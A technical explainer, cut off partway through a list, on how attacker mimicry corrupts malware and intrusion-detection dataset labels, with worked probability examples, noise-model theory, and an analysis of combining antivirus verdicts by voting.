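# Label noise in security datasets when attackers imitate benign behaviour

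## How security data gets its labels, and what imitation does to them

Each record in a labelled security dataset has a label, either malicious or benign. The record may be a program file, a network connection, an email, a card payment or a user account. The dataset also contains each record's features, which are measurements such as the functions a program calls, the bytes a connection carried or the age of the account that sent a message. To train a detector, developers run a learning algorithm that looks for combinations of features that go with each label. The detector then uses these combinations to classify unlabelled records. Researchers also use labels to measure how often the detector is right.

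Both uses assume that the labels are correct, but many are not. A record's true label is y, and its label in the dataset is ỹ, with 1 for malicious and 0 for benign. Label noise is disagreement between the two. Ransomware labelled benign, for example, has y = 1 and ỹ = 0. Attackers have most reason to want this kind of error, and they produce it by mimicry, which means deliberately imitating benign behaviour in whatever the labeller or detector can see. A malicious record is a mimic if it looks benign in the available features, and an overt attack otherwise.

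### Where the labels come from

Analysing millions of program files by hand would take too long, so builders of malware datasets mostly rely on the verdicts of antivirus engines. They usually get these from VirusTotal, a web service that scans an uploaded file with dozens of engines from different vendors. As *MH-1M* (2025), a dataset of 1.34 million Android apps, explains, a report may show that 34 of 72 engines flagged a file, and the dataset builder has to choose how many detections make a file "malware". Some engines flag files more readily than others, so changing the threshold can change a file's class. According to *Trust Under Siege* (2025), researchers often collect benign files from well-monitored repositories, which means trusting someone else's screening. Other researchers then reuse datasets labelled in these ways. *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026)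 traces the labels of EMBER, a public malware dataset, back to VirusTotal and names three detection models that researchers trained or evaluated on EMBER.

Written detection rules do a similar job for network traffic. An intrusion detection system compares traffic with a list of patterns and raises an alert on a match, so a dataset builder can run one over stored traffic and keep the alerts as labels. The survey *Weakly Supervised Anomaly Detection* (2023) treats such rules as "weak" labels, less accurate than an analyst's judgement but useful because they encode what defenders already know. However, the rules detect only known attacks, as the traffic-labelling survey *Datasets are not Enough* (Guerra, Catania and Veas, 2021) points out, and experts have to keep updating them.

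Guerra and colleagues also describe a method that labels traffic by time, regardless of how it looks. Researchers build a closed network, let it run normally for a while, then start malware at a known time and stop it at another. They label everything inside that window 1 and everything outside it 0, so mimicry cannot change the label. Other labelling errors remain. Garcia (2015), in *The Importance of Good Labels in Security Datasets*, notes that during the window an infected computer still receives ordinary packets from the office printer, generates routine operating-system traffic and may be attacked by unrelated machines. The staged attacks are also limited to those the researchers thought of.

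Labelling by human analysts is expensive. *SIR-Bench* (2026), a benchmark built on simulated security incidents, used five engineers with three to eight years' experience in incident response. One engineer labelled each case and a second reviewed it. They agreed on 94.2% of decisions about whether an incident was a real attack, which gives a kappa of 0.87, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. High agreement doesn't guarantee accurate labels, though, because two engineers who read the same log can both miss the same well-disguised intrusion.

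Grading in everyday security work is less complete. In Microsoft's GUIDE dataset, which covers 6,100 organisations, the customers' own analysts supplied the incident grades. *AI-Driven Guided Response for Security Operation Centers with Microsoft Copilot for Security* (2024), which introduced the dataset, reports that analysts do not grade every type of incident and alert, and that this biases models trained on the grades. Analysts also cannot grade an attack that raises no alert.

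Users also label messages when they press "spam" or "not spam". Sculley and Cormack describe this feedback as often mistaken, inconsistent or even maliciously inaccurate. Language models are the newest source of labels. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse et al., 2025) reviewed 72 papers on language models and security, checking for several problems, including model-generated labels that nobody had validated. It found this problem wholly, partly or probably present in 15 of the papers, nine of which discussed it.

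The time labelling takes explains much of this borrowing. *Towards a better labeling process for network security datasets* (Garcia and Valeros, 2023) estimates that labelling a dataset takes at least as long as generating it. Of the 36 network datasets the paper reviews, only 11 had labels on individual connections. Fourteen had them in file or directory names, so one label covered a whole capture. Seven had them only in documentation, and the reviewers found no usable labels in the other four.

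Benign labels are the least reliable. Researchers can run malware unattended in a laboratory, but to collect normal traffic they need real people behaving normally on machines that somebody has checked, and privacy rules then make that traffic hard to publish. So a benign label often means only that nothing flagged the record.

### The circularity

A labeller who decides by examining the record relies on evidence that the attacker controls. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018), an overview that draws on attacks against Google's services, describes underground businesses that test a malicious file against all antivirus software before its release. It also describes businesses that repackage files until no engine detects them and sell the result, with a warranty, as "fully undetectable" (FUD).

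*MASCOT* (2025), a collection of malware source code, obtained VirusTotal reports for 1,161 compiled programs. It found that 9.9% of the specimens were fully undetectable (FUD), meaning that their own readme files showed them to be malicious but VirusTotal did not detect them. A dataset builder who relied on VirusTotal alone would have had no grounds for labelling them malware. The figure describes one collection and is weak evidence about malware in general circulation. It is still informative because the evidence that these programs were malicious came from their readme files, which were separate from the compiled programs the engines judged.

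If such a file enters a training set with ỹ = 0, the learning algorithm counts its features as signs of harmlessness, and the detector becomes more likely to pass similar files. If such detectors help label next year's data, they repeat the mistake. Merging many verdicts does not necessarily prevent this. *AndroTruth* (2025) points out that tools that combine antivirus outputs into a family name for each piece of malware have no verified truth to consult, so they may pass on a mistake that several engines share. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, call the lack of reliable labels a chicken-and-egg problem. Training a good detector requires good labels, which at this scale would take a good detector to produce.

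Antivirus engines and learned detectors do not always use the same evidence. Yang and colleagues stress that the engines still rely heavily on particular byte patterns, while learned detectors summarise broader properties of a file. A small edit can therefore flip the engine's verdict and leave the detector's features almost unchanged. The edited file gets a benign label but still lies among known malware in the feature space, where each record is a point whose coordinates are its features, so somebody may notice the error. A mimic's wrong label is much harder to find because the mimic lies among benign records, where a benign label looks normal.

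### Random, feature-dependent and adversarial noise

Write x for a record's features. Two error rates then describe a label source:

- ρ₁(x) = P(ỹ = 0 | y = 1, x), the chance that a malicious record with features x gets a benign label;
- ρ₀(x) = P(ỹ = 1 | y = 0, x), the chance that a benign record with features x gets a malicious one.

Under random label noise, both rates are constant, so every record in a class is equally likely to be mislabelled. *Noisy Label Learning for Security Defects* (2022) calls it naive to assume that errors are independent of features, and states the assumption in a stricter form, with one flip probability for all labels. Under feature-dependent label noise, which the literature usually calls instance-dependent, the rates change with x because some records are harder to judge than others.

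The evidence in security favours the second description. Kolcz and Cormack, working with email data, found that uniform noise is rare in practice and that labelling errors can depend substantially on a message's content. *Low-Quality Training Data Only?* (2023), a study of detectors for encrypted malicious traffic, relabelled whole types of malware as normal to simulate an administrator who fails to recognise them. It also relabelled normal connections to little-known domains as malicious. Most of the existing methods it compared did worse with these errors than with randomly placed ones.

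Adversarial label noise is noise that an attacker chooses. *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination* (2022) examines the worst case for support vector machines. *Rethinking Noisy Label Models* (2021) simulates hostile labellers who give whichever wrong answer they expect to confuse the learner most. Such labellers can misjudge the truth, and in one run an adversary would have accidentally given the correct label for 1,168 records.

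Mimicry falls between these categories. The errors it causes are feature-dependent, because the labeller follows its usual procedure and mislabels a certain kind of record, and the attacker chooses which kind. He cannot set ỹ directly, but he chooses x and will keep moving it towards wherever ρ₁(x) is highest. The labelling procedure does not guarantee that ρ₁(x) stays below one half there, and where it exceeds one half, most malicious records carry the wrong label.

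### Three threats to a label

In **evasion**, an attacker disguises a malicious record, and an honest labeller examines it and labels it 0 (benign). This is the threat that mimicry poses. The wrong label is a by-product of the attacker's effort to get the file to run or the payment to clear, and he may never have thought about anyone's training data.

**Benign items made to look malicious.** Here the error runs the other way, and a benign item (y = 0) is labelled malicious (ỹ = 1). In *Trust under siege* (2026), the journal version of the 2025 preprint, Lan, Demetrio and colleagues call it label spoofing when attackers plant small malicious patterns in legitimate software so that antivirus engines flag it. The victim is the legitimate developer, whose program a detector may later block. Yang and colleagues showed that attackers can change labels in either direction, and that detectors trained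 on the altered labels misjudged the targeted programs while their scores on clean test data barely changed.

When the public supplies labels, attackers can tamper with them directly by submitting false ones. *Spam or ham?* (Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2011) studied web mail providers that let users vote on what counts as spam. It reports that spammers had begun to use bots to control large numbers of compromised accounts and vote "not spam" on their own messages. Virus Bulletin (2010) covered a lawsuit in which Microsoft accused a spammer of gaming its filters by using phony accounts to mark messages as "not spam". Bursztein later counted at least four large attempts of this kind against Gmail between late November 2017 and early 2018.

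When attackers tamper with labels, every false vote comes from an account, and the defender can restrict accounts. Bursztein recommends limiting how much any small group of users can contribute to the training data. Evasion gives the defender no attacker account to restrict, because the labeller acted in good faith and excluding it would also discard its correct labels.

Clean-label poisoning is a different problem because the labels are already correct, so relabelling cannot help. *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments*, by Severi, Boboila and colleagues, describes attackers who plant a pattern in a few benign training records so that the detector learns to pass malicious records carrying the same pattern.

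### A running example

This example uses an invented dataset of 10,000 records, of which 9,000 are benign and 1,000 are malicious. Of the malicious records, 700 are overt attacks and 300 are mimics. The mimics share a region of feature space with 2,700 benign records, and the other 6,300 benign records lie elsewhere.

The label source correctly flags 95% of overt attacks and 10% of mimics. It wrongly flags 1% of benign records, both inside and outside the shared region. In the notation above, ρ₁ is 0.05 for overt attacks and 0.90 for mimics, and ρ₀ is 0.01.

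| Group | Records | True label y | Observed ỹ = 1 | Observed ỹ = 0 | Wrong labels |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Overt attacks | 700 | 1 | 665 | 35 | 35 |
| Mimics | 300 | 1 | 30 | 270 | 270 |
| Benign, shared region | 2,700 | 0 | 27 | 2,673 | 27 |
| Benign, elsewhere | 6,300 | 0 | 63 | 6,237 | 63 |
| Total | 10,000 | | 785 | 9,215 | 395 |

The dataset has 395 wrong labels: 270 mimics labelled benign, 35 missed overt attacks and 90 false alarms. That is 3.95% of the dataset, so a builder could truthfully advertise the labels as 96% accurate.

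Of the 1,000 malicious records, 305 (30.5%) have the wrong label. Recall, the share of malicious records that are flagged, is 695 out of 1,000, or 69.5%. Precision, the share of flagged records that are malicious, is 695 out of 785, or about 88.5%. The overall error rate looks small because benign records, which the source rarely mislabels, outnumber malicious ones nine to one.

The errors are also uneven within the malicious class. Mimics are 3% of the records but account for 68% of the wrong labels. In the shared region, 300 of 3,000 records are malicious, a true rate of 10%, but the dataset labels only 57 as malicious, or 1.9%, and 27 of those are false alarms. If the same 30.5% error rate had applied to malicious records at random, more than 200 of the 300 mimics would have kept their correct label, but only 30 did. An algorithm trained on this dataset therefore sees many labelled examples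 of overt attacks and very few of disguised ones.

### The standard advice

Arp and colleagues examined 30 papers from leading security conferences and listed ten common pitfalls, including label inaccuracy. They first recommend verifying labels wherever possible, for instance by investigating a detector's false positives or a random sample by hand. Where noise may remain, they give developers three options. Developers can use robust models or loss functions (a loss function is the formula that penalises a prediction for departing from its label) to reduce the influence of a single bad label. They can model the noise by estimating how labels go wrong and building that into training. Or they can clean the data by removing or correcting suspect labels before training. Arp and colleagues test one cleaning method themselves, and they warn against dropping uncertain records from the test data.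 They also suggest waiting to label until verdicts have settled.

This is sensible advice, and it works best when the errors stand out. An apparent false positive is a record that the detector flags but the dataset labels benign, so a reviewer who checks only these will miss any mimics that the detector has learned to pass. A random sample does better, since about three in 100 records drawn from the 9,215 labelled benign in the example would be mimics. But a reviewer who sees only the features that led to the wrong labels has little reason to change those labels.

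The three remedies for leftover noise also depend on where the errors fall. Sculley and Cormack tested several modifications meant to make spam filters tolerate bad labels. The modifications worked against uniform random noise, but the natural errors of human users remained a challenge, even though those users were mostly not being deliberately deceived. In the example's shared region, where attackers do deceive deliberately, the 30 correctly labelled mimics are the malicious records whose labels differ from their neighbours'.

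## Deciding whether the true labels can be recovered at all

In the running example, 270 of the 300 mimics are labelled benign. A cleaning method has only the features and the observed labels to find them with, so its success depends on how much information those still contain about the true labels. We can work out much of this with basic probability before choosing an algorithm.

### The noise equation

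Let p(x) be the true probability that a record with features x is malicious, and p̃(x) the probability that its observed label is malicious. With enough data, we can estimate p̃(x) by counting the observed labels among records with those features, but we can't estimate p(x) this way because the true labels are missing.

A malicious label can arise in two ways. Either the record is malicious and the labeller catches it, with probability (1 − ρ₁(x))p(x), or the record is benign and the labeller raises a false alarm, with probability ρ₀(x)(1 − p(x)). Adding these gives the noise equation:

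p̃(x) = (1 − ρ₁(x)) p(x) + ρ₀(x) (1 − p(x))

Collecting the terms in p(x) gives a more useful form:

p̃(x) = ρ₀(x) + (1 − ρ₀(x) − ρ₁(x)) p(x)

The factor 1 − ρ₀(x) − ρ₁(x) is a slope: the amount by which the observed rate rises as the true rate goes from 0 to 1. Someone who knows both error rates can solve for the true rate, provided the slope isn't zero:

p(x) = (p̃(x) − ρ₀(x)) / (1 − ρ₀(x) − ρ₁(x))

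*Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) proves this for error rates that vary with x, assuming that ρ₀(x) + ρ₁(x) is below 1 everywhere. If the sum is 1, the slope is zero and the observed rate equals ρ₀(x) whatever the true rate is.

A labeller who sees only x produces this case. They are equally likely to flag a malicious record and a benign one with the same x, so 1 − ρ₁(x) = ρ₀(x) and the two rates sum to 1. This is the circularity described in the previous section. Observed labels add information about a record only if the labeller had evidence that the features leave out.

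For simplicity, suppose that all 3,000 records in the shared region have the same x. The slope there is 1 − 0.01 − 0.90 = 0.09, so the label source had a little evidence beyond x, perhaps a byte pattern that the detector's features do not record. The slope is 0.94 for overt attacks and the benign records outside the region.

### Why random noise is repairable

Under random label noise, ρ₀ and ρ₁ are constant, so the noise equation makes the observed rate p̃(x) a linear function of the true rate p(x). If ρ₀ + ρ₁ is below 1, this function is increasing, so ranking records by observed rate gives the same order as ranking them by true rate.

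The noise does move the threshold, so a developer who wants to flag every record with p(x) above t should flag those with p̃(x) above ρ₀ + (1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁)t. If the example's overall error rates, 30.5% for malicious records and 1% for benign ones, applied at random, the slope would be 0.685, and a threshold of 0.5 on the true rate would become about 0.35 on the observed rate. A region that was 10% malicious would show an observed rate of 0.079, and one that was 3% malicious would show 0.031. The observed rates differ from the true ones but rank the two regions correctly.

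Ranking therefore doesn't require knowing the error rates. *Weakly Supervised AUC Optimization* (2023) makes the same point about AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen malicious record scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one. Under random noise, a learner that maximises AUC on noisy labels is also optimising for AUC on clean ones.

Setting the threshold requires the noise rates, which the dataset may not reveal. If observed rates run from 0.01 to 0.95 across a dataset, the true rates might run from 0 to 1, with noise rates ρ₀ = 0.01 and ρ₁ = 0.05. Or the labels might be perfect, and the true rates might also run from 0.01 to 0.95. *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (2026) gives an algebraic example of the same ambiguity and calls the model "fundamentally unidentifiable" without known noise rates or further assumptions. *Bayes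 classifier cannot be learned from noisy responses with unknown noise rates* (2023) states the consequence in its title, for noise that does not depend on the features. The Bayes classifier is the one that makes the fewest errors possible with the given features.

### How mimicry reverses the ranking

Once the error rates depend on x, each region of feature space has its own line. Compare the shared region with an invented region where attacks are rarer but do not imitate anything:

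| Region | True rate p | ρ₁ | ρ₀ | Observed rate p̃ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Shared with mimics | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.019 |
| No mimicry | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.038 |

The region with more than three times as many attacks per record has half the observed attack rate of the other region. A detector that learned these labels perfectly would send analysts to the wrong region first. Moving the threshold would not help, because any threshold low enough to flag the shared region also flags the safer one.

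The reversal doesn't require a carefully chosen comparison. With error rates of 0.05 and 0.01, any region where more than about 1% of records are malicious has a higher observed rate than the shared region. Even if every record in the shared region were malicious, its observed rate would only reach 0.10, because the labeller would miss nine attacks in ten.

The shared region meets the usual safety condition, ρ₀ + ρ₁ < 1, with a sum of 0.91, so the labels are still informative within the region. The comparison between regions fails because their slopes differ by a factor of ten, which the condition does not detect.

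Some feature-dependent noise does leave the ranking intact. Menon and colleagues prove that it survives if the noise meets three conditions:

- The error rates depend on x only through a score that rises with p(x).
- Both error rates peak where the true label is most uncertain, near p(x) = 1/2, as they might for a human annotator who struggles with borderline cases.
- The difference ρ₁ − ρ₀ never grows as p(x) grows.

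Mimicry breaks the condition on the difference, which is 0.04 in the region without mimicry and 0.89 in the more malicious shared region. Menon and colleagues show that the ranking can fail when only this condition is missing. In their counterexample, a labeller never misses an attack but raises false alarms at a fixed rate wherever p(x) is at most 1/2, and none above that. With a false-alarm rate of 0.4, the observed rate is 0.70 at p(x) = 1/2 and drops to about 0.50 just above it.

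The result for plain accuracy is more encouraging. Suppose malicious and benign records with the same features x have the same chance f(x) of a wrong label, and that chance is below one half. Then the probability that a record is malicious, p(x), and the probability that it is labelled malicious, p̃(x), always fall on the same side of 1/2. A detector that flags records that are more likely malicious than not can therefore use the noisy labels unchanged.

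But attacks are rare, and few security teams would review only records that are at least 50% likely to be malicious. For any other threshold t, the correct cut on the observed rate is t + f(x)(1 − 2t), which varies from record to record. A team that wanted to review every record with at least a 10% chance of being malicious would need a cut of 0.108 where f(x) is 0.01 and 0.42 where it is 0.4. Finding those cuts requires knowing f(x), and mimicry violates the assumption of equal rates anyway.

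### Two worlds with the same data

One might hope that a clever enough method could detect the mimicry and correct for it. The noise equation rules this out, because one observed rate can come from very different true rates. Here are two accounts of the shared region, one with many attacks and one with few:

| Shared region, 3,000 records | Many attacks | Few attacks |
|---|---:|---:|
| True rate p | 0.10 | 0.01 |
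| ρ₁ | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| ρ₀ | 0.01 | 0.0101 |
| Malicious records | 300 | 30 |
| Attacks labelled benign | 270 | 3 |
| False alarms | 27 | 30 |
| Records labelled malicious | 57 | 57 |
| Observed rate p̃ | 0.019 | 0.019 |

The features and observed labels are the same in both worlds, so any method that uses only these inputs must give the same answer in both. If it correctly estimates 300 attacks in one world, it is wrong by 270 in the other. More data would only make the 0.019 figure more precise. *Convex and Non-convex Approaches for Statistical Inference with Class-Conditional Noisy Labels* (2019) makes the general point that different pairs of true probability and error rates can lead to the same observed probability, so the data identify neither.

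The world with few attacks also looks more ordinary, because its error rates are close to those in the rest of the dataset. The world with many attacks requires a labeller whose error rate jumps in one place. An analyst who preferred the simpler explanation would conclude that the labels were nearly clean. That preference is reasonable when errors come from carelessness, but much less safe when an attacker has been looking for the place where the labeller fails.

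In *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, Im and Grigas (2023) derive a lower bound on error from this ambiguity. The worst-case error a learner adds to the unavoidable minimum is at least proportional to the average noise rate. They conclude that learning from noisy samples is impossible without clean samples or strong assumptions about the data.

For two classes, Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, measure the signal at x by dividing p̃(x) − 1/2 by p(x) − 1/2, where p̃ and p are the probabilities of one class under the noisy and true labels. They set negative results to zero, so zero signal means that the majority noisy label at x is wrong. If a share ε of records can lie where the signal is zero, no learner using only noisy labels can guarantee an added error below ε/2.

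These bounds concern accuracy, which doesn't capture most of the harm that mimicry does. In the shared region, the signal measure is (0.019 − 0.5)/(0.10 − 0.5), or about 1.2, above the 1 that perfect labels would give. The most accurate decision is to call the whole region benign with either true or noisy labels, and the noisy labels favour that decision more strongly. The measure would drop to zero only if mimics outnumbered benign records there. If the true rate were 0.6 and the error rates were the same, the observed rate would be 0.064, so the majority label would be wrong.

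### Wrong labels and overlapping classes

Correcting every label in the shared region would raise its observed rate from 0.019 to 0.10 and correctly place it above the region with a true rate of 0.03. But if all 3,000 records have the same features, a detector must still treat them all alike, even though only 300 are malicious. Flagging them all would cause 2,700 false alarms.

The remaining problem is that the classes overlap, which they would do even if every record were labelled correctly. The amount of overlap limits how well any detector can perform. Let P₁ be the distribution of features among attacks and P₀ the distribution among benign records. The total variation distance between them, TV, is the largest value of P₁(A) − P₀(A) over all sets A of feature values. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap.

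Now take any detector, and let A be the set of feature values that it flags. Its recall is P₁(A). Its false-positive rate, the share of benign records that it flags, is P₀(A). Since TV is the maximum of that difference over all sets,

recall − false-positive rate = P₁(A) − P₀(A) ≤ TV

The limit also applies to a detector that flags some records at random. Using one is equivalent to choosing the set A at random, so its difference is an average of the differences for the possible sets, which cannot exceed the largest of them.

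This proof does not use labels, so the limit holds for any learning algorithm, even with perfect labels and unlimited training data. It also applies to a person or model that relabels records from the same features.

Suppose that, with a richer set of features, the distance between mimics and benign records in the shared region is 0.2. A detector with a 1% false-positive rate there can catch at most 21% of the mimics, or 63 out of 300, alongside 27 false alarms. To catch 90% of the mimics, it would have to flag at least 70% of the benign records, which is 1,890 false alarms. Actual performance can be worse, because a detector reaches the limit only if the few mimics that differ from benign records fall where benign records rarely do.

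Cleaning changes labels but not features, so it cannot increase the distance between the benign and malicious classes. Adding new evidence as a feature can increase it. For example, if two network connections match in size and timing, a record of which program opened each one may separate them. An added feature never reduces the distance, because the detector can ignore it, but a feature that the attacker can also imitate may add nothing.

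A team that misses most mimics therefore needs to find out whether its features separate the classes. If they do and the labels are wrong, correct labels are worth paying for. If the classes overlap, the money is better spent on collecting new information about each record.

### The classical noise models

Theorists have studied noisy labels since the 1980s, and their models differ mainly in how much freedom they give whoever causes the errors. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) surveys these models. It concentrates on those in which a fixed rule gives each x one true label, which excludes overlap between the classes and so isolates the effect of noise.

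**Random classification noise**, which Angluin and Laird introduced in 1988, flips every label with the same probability η, below one half. Let R be a classifier's true error rate. It disagrees with an observed label either by being wrong about a correctly labelled record, with probability R(1 − η), or by being right about a mislabelled one, with probability (1 − R)η. In total its disagreement rate is

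η + (1 − 2η)R

This rises with R, so the classifier that disagrees least with the noisy labels is also the most accurate one. The noise makes classifiers harder to tell apart and so increases the amount of data needed. To choose among |H| candidates and get an error below ε with probability at least 1 − δ, Diochnos proves that this many records are enough:

2 ln(2|H|/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2η_b)²)

Here η_b is a known upper bound on the noise rate. By this formula, learning requires about six times as many records as with clean labels when the bound is 0.3, 100 times as many at 0.45 and 2,500 times as many at 0.49. Class-conditional noise is a less restrictive model that allows each class its own rate. One rate may exceed one half, as long as the rates sum to less than 1.

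Massart noise lets the flip probability vary with x but keeps it below a fixed bound under one half, so the correct label is more likely than the wrong one at every x. Tsybakov noise lets the probability approach one half, provided it does so for few records. Mimics violate both conditions because their labels are wrong 90% of the time.

Even where the Massart condition holds, the available guarantees can be weak for security. Diochnos cites an efficient algorithm for learning linear classifiers that disagree with the noisy labels at a rate no higher than about the noise bound. If that bound were 8% in the running example, a detector that flagged nothing would meet the guarantee, because it would disagree with only 7.85% of the observed labels.

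Constant-partition noise matches the structure of the running example more closely. It divides records into a fixed number of groups by features and true label, and gives each group its own noise rate. In the example, the groups are overt attacks, mimics and benign records. But the model usually requires every rate to be below one half, so the mimics again fall outside it.

Under **malicious noise**, an adversary can alter a randomly selected share of the records. In a restricted version, he can change only their labels, and learning still works with enough data if that share is below one half. In the full version, which Kearns and Li analysed, he can also change the features, and the tolerable share is much lower.

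Their proof is another case of two worlds. Suppose that there are only two kinds of record, u and v, and that a share ε of the honest ones are v. Two candidate rules agree about u and disagree about v. With probability η, the adversary replaces the next record with a v that carries the wrong label. A learner then receives correctly labelled v's at the rate (1 − η)ε and wrongly labelled ones at the rate η. If those rates are equal, the data look the same whichever rule is true. The learner must be wrong about v under one of the rules, which is an error of ε. Setting (1 − η)ε = η and solving gives

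ε = η / (1 − η)

No learner can guarantee an error below this limit. If the 3.95% of wrong labels in the running example came from such an adversary, the limit would be about 4.1%, or 411 errors in 10,000 records. A detector that missed all 300 mimics and made no other mistake would be well below it. So even the best possible guarantee in this model doesn't ensure that a detector will catch any mimics.

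Diochnos separates all of these models from poisoning, in which the attacker has a fixed budget of changes and chooses which records to change. In one of his examples, this choice lets an attacker who can flip slightly more than ε/2 of the labels force an error of at least ε. The attacker picks groups of records that make up just over ε of the data and flips a bare majority of the labels in each, so the learner adopts the wrong label for those groups.

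Mimicry resembles poisoning because the attacker influences which samples are mislabelled by choosing their features. The attacker has less freedom than a poisoner, since mimicry only causes malicious samples to be labelled benign, and the disguised samples must still carry out the attack. Models that treat label errors as random leave out the attacker's main advantage, which is this influence over the errors.

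There is also little theory on the measures that security teams care about. Diochnos notes that recent work obtained guarantees of high recall and high precision under random classification noise, and that many other noise models have yet to be studied.

### What would make recovery possible

Recovering the true labels requires information from outside the noisy dataset. The most direct kind is the error rates themselves. *Convex and Non-convex Approaches* gives an example from deep mutational scanning, a laboratory technique for measuring the effects of many protein mutations, where earlier experiments had established the rates. In the shared region, if we know that the error rates are 0.90 and 0.01, we can calculate the true 0.10 from the observed 0.019.

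Small errors in the assumed error rates change the estimate a lot, however, because the calculation divides by a slope of only 0.09. Assuming that ρ₁ is 0.85 gives an estimate of 0.064, while assuming 0.95 gives 0.225. Raising only ρ₀, from 0.01 to 0.015, cuts the estimate to 0.047. A published error rate for a labelling tool is unlikely to be that precise for attacks designed to fool it.

If the noise is random, a developer can estimate the error rates from records whose true labels are beyond doubt. Where p(x) is 0, the observed rate equals ρ₀, and where p(x) is 1, it equals 1 − ρ₁. Many methods that use a noise transition matrix, a table of these error rates, depend on some such assumption. In the running example, these records are the overt attacks, which give ρ₁ = 0.05, and the benign records outside the shared region, which give ρ₀ = 0.01. Both rates are correct for the records they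 came from, but applying them to the shared region gives an estimate of about 29 malicious records when there are 300.

Under weaker assumptions, less can be recovered about the true labels. If every error rate is below one half and the classes do not overlap, the majority label at each x is correct. If the noise meets the conditions that Menon and colleagues set out, the ranking is correct. But *Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning under a Structural Causal Model* (2021) warns that assumptions such as a bound on the noise rates are hard to check from noisy data alone. Assuming a particular formula for p(x) can also make the rates identifiable in theory, but *Convex and Non-convex Approaches* cautions that slight departures from the formula can produce very different estimates. Estimators that treat benign labels as unknown must also assume something about which attacks get labelled.

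The remaining option is to establish the true labels of some of the records. In a random sample of 100 records from the shared region, investigators would expect to find about ten attacks in the world with many attacks and about one in the world with few. This difference is usually enough to tell the two worlds apart, provided the investigators use evidence the attackers did not disguise.

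## Combining the verdicts of several labellers

Before paying for investigations, dataset builders usually try combining the verdicts of several labellers, such as antivirus engines, analysts or members of the public. This works well against careless errors, because labellers who make mistakes independently rarely make them on the same record. But when attackers imitate benign behaviour, whatever fools one labeller often fools the others, so combining their verdicts works badly.

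### Majority vote

Under majority vote, a record gets the label that more than half of the labellers give it. Suppose five labellers, unconnected with the label source in the running example, each detect 90% of overt attacks and 20% of mimics, and wrongly flag 1% of benign records. Within each of these three groups, their errors are independent, so one labeller's mistake on a record doesn't change the chance that another will make it.

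The vote catches an overt attack if three, four or all five labellers flag it. There are ten ways to pick three labellers out of five and five ways to pick four, so the probability is

10(0.9)³(0.1)² + 5(0.9)⁴(0.1) + (0.9)⁵ ≈ 0.073 + 0.328 + 0.590 ≈ 0.991

The majority detects 99.1% of overt attacks, compared with 90% for a single labeller. For mimics, the same sum gives

10(0.2)³(0.8)² + 5(0.2)⁴(0.8) + (0.2)⁵ ≈ 0.0512 + 0.0064 + 0.0003 ≈ 0.058

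The majority vote detects only 5.8% of mimics, less than a third of what one labeller detects alone. Adding labellers lowers this rate further. With fifteen labellers, the majority vote detects 0.4% of mimics, although it detects more than 99.99% of overt attacks.

Condorcet's jury theorem, from the eighteenth century, describes this pattern. Adding independent voters improves a majority if each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, and harms it if each is more likely to be wrong. The effect of voting therefore depends on the labellers' accuracy on the kind of record in question, which an average can hide. If 70% of attacks are overt and 30% are mimics, each labeller detects 69% of attacks overall, well above half, and a majority vote raises that to 71%. Someone who checked only the overall figure would see a small improvement and miss the sharp fall in the detection of mimics.

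### Fixed thresholds

A fixed threshold labels a record malicious if at least t labellers flag it. Majority vote among five is the case t = 3. Lowering t recovers some mimics at the cost of more false alarms:

| Flags required | Overt attacks caught | Mimics caught | Benign records mislabelled |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | over 99.9% | 67.2% | 4.9% |
| 2 | over 99.9% | 26.3% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 99.1% | 5.8% | 0.001% |
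| 4 | 91.9% | 0.7% | under 0.001% |
| 5 | 59.0% | 0.03% | under 0.001% |

Flagging a record on a single vote catches more mimics than requiring two votes, but it also mislabels many more benign records. In a collection of 100,000 benign records and 100 mimics, t = 1 catches 67 mimics and mislabels about 4,900 benign records, while t = 2 catches 26 mimics and mislabels 98 benign records. The best threshold therefore depends on how common mimics are, which the builder usually doesn't know.

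Researchers have mostly chosen thresholds by intuition. *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines* (Zhu, Shi et al., 2020) surveyed 115 academic papers that used VirusTotal. Fifty labelled a file malicious if at least one engine flagged it, 15 used a fixed threshold of five or more engines, and four required at least half of the engines to flag it.

A threshold on the number of votes treats every labeller's vote as equally informative. It also treats a given count as equally strong evidence for every kind of record and at every date, although ten detections may be few for a well-known virus and many for a program that appeared yesterday.

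### Lists of trusted engines

Some researchers count only the verdicts of engines they trust. This assumes that those engines are accurate on the records at hand, and that a good reputation is evidence of that accuracy. Ten of the surveyed papers took this approach, and Zhu and colleagues found no clear criterion for how the papers chose their engines. One paper relied on five engines, only two of which appeared on another paper's list.

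The same study tested nine engines that earlier papers had singled out. Most performed well, but F-Secure was easily influenced by other engines and had below-par accuracy. Four of the nine raised many false alarms on harmless programs whose code had been obfuscated (scrambled to make it hard to read). Legitimate developers also obfuscate code, often to protect it from copying.

An engine's reputation is a particularly poor guide to how well it detects attacks that imitate benign behaviour. Vendors and testers can score an engine only on attacks that somebody has identified, so an attack that every engine misses doesn't lower any engine's score. A short list of labellers can still help if it includes one that uses different evidence, but if most of the list must agree, the others will outvote it.

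### Dawid–Skene weighting

In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene proposed a way to estimate each labeller's reliability from the votes alone. Let αⱼ be the probability that labeller j flags a malicious record, βⱼ the probability that they flag a benign one, and π the share of records that are malicious. The method has four steps:

1. Give each record a provisional probability of being malicious, such as the share of labellers who flagged it.
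2. Treat those probabilities as correct and use them to estimate π and every αⱼ and βⱼ.
3. Recalculate each record's probability with Bayes' rule. Start from the odds π/(1 − π), multiply by αⱼ/βⱼ for each labeller who flagged the record, and multiply by (1 − αⱼ)/(1 − βⱼ) for each who did not.
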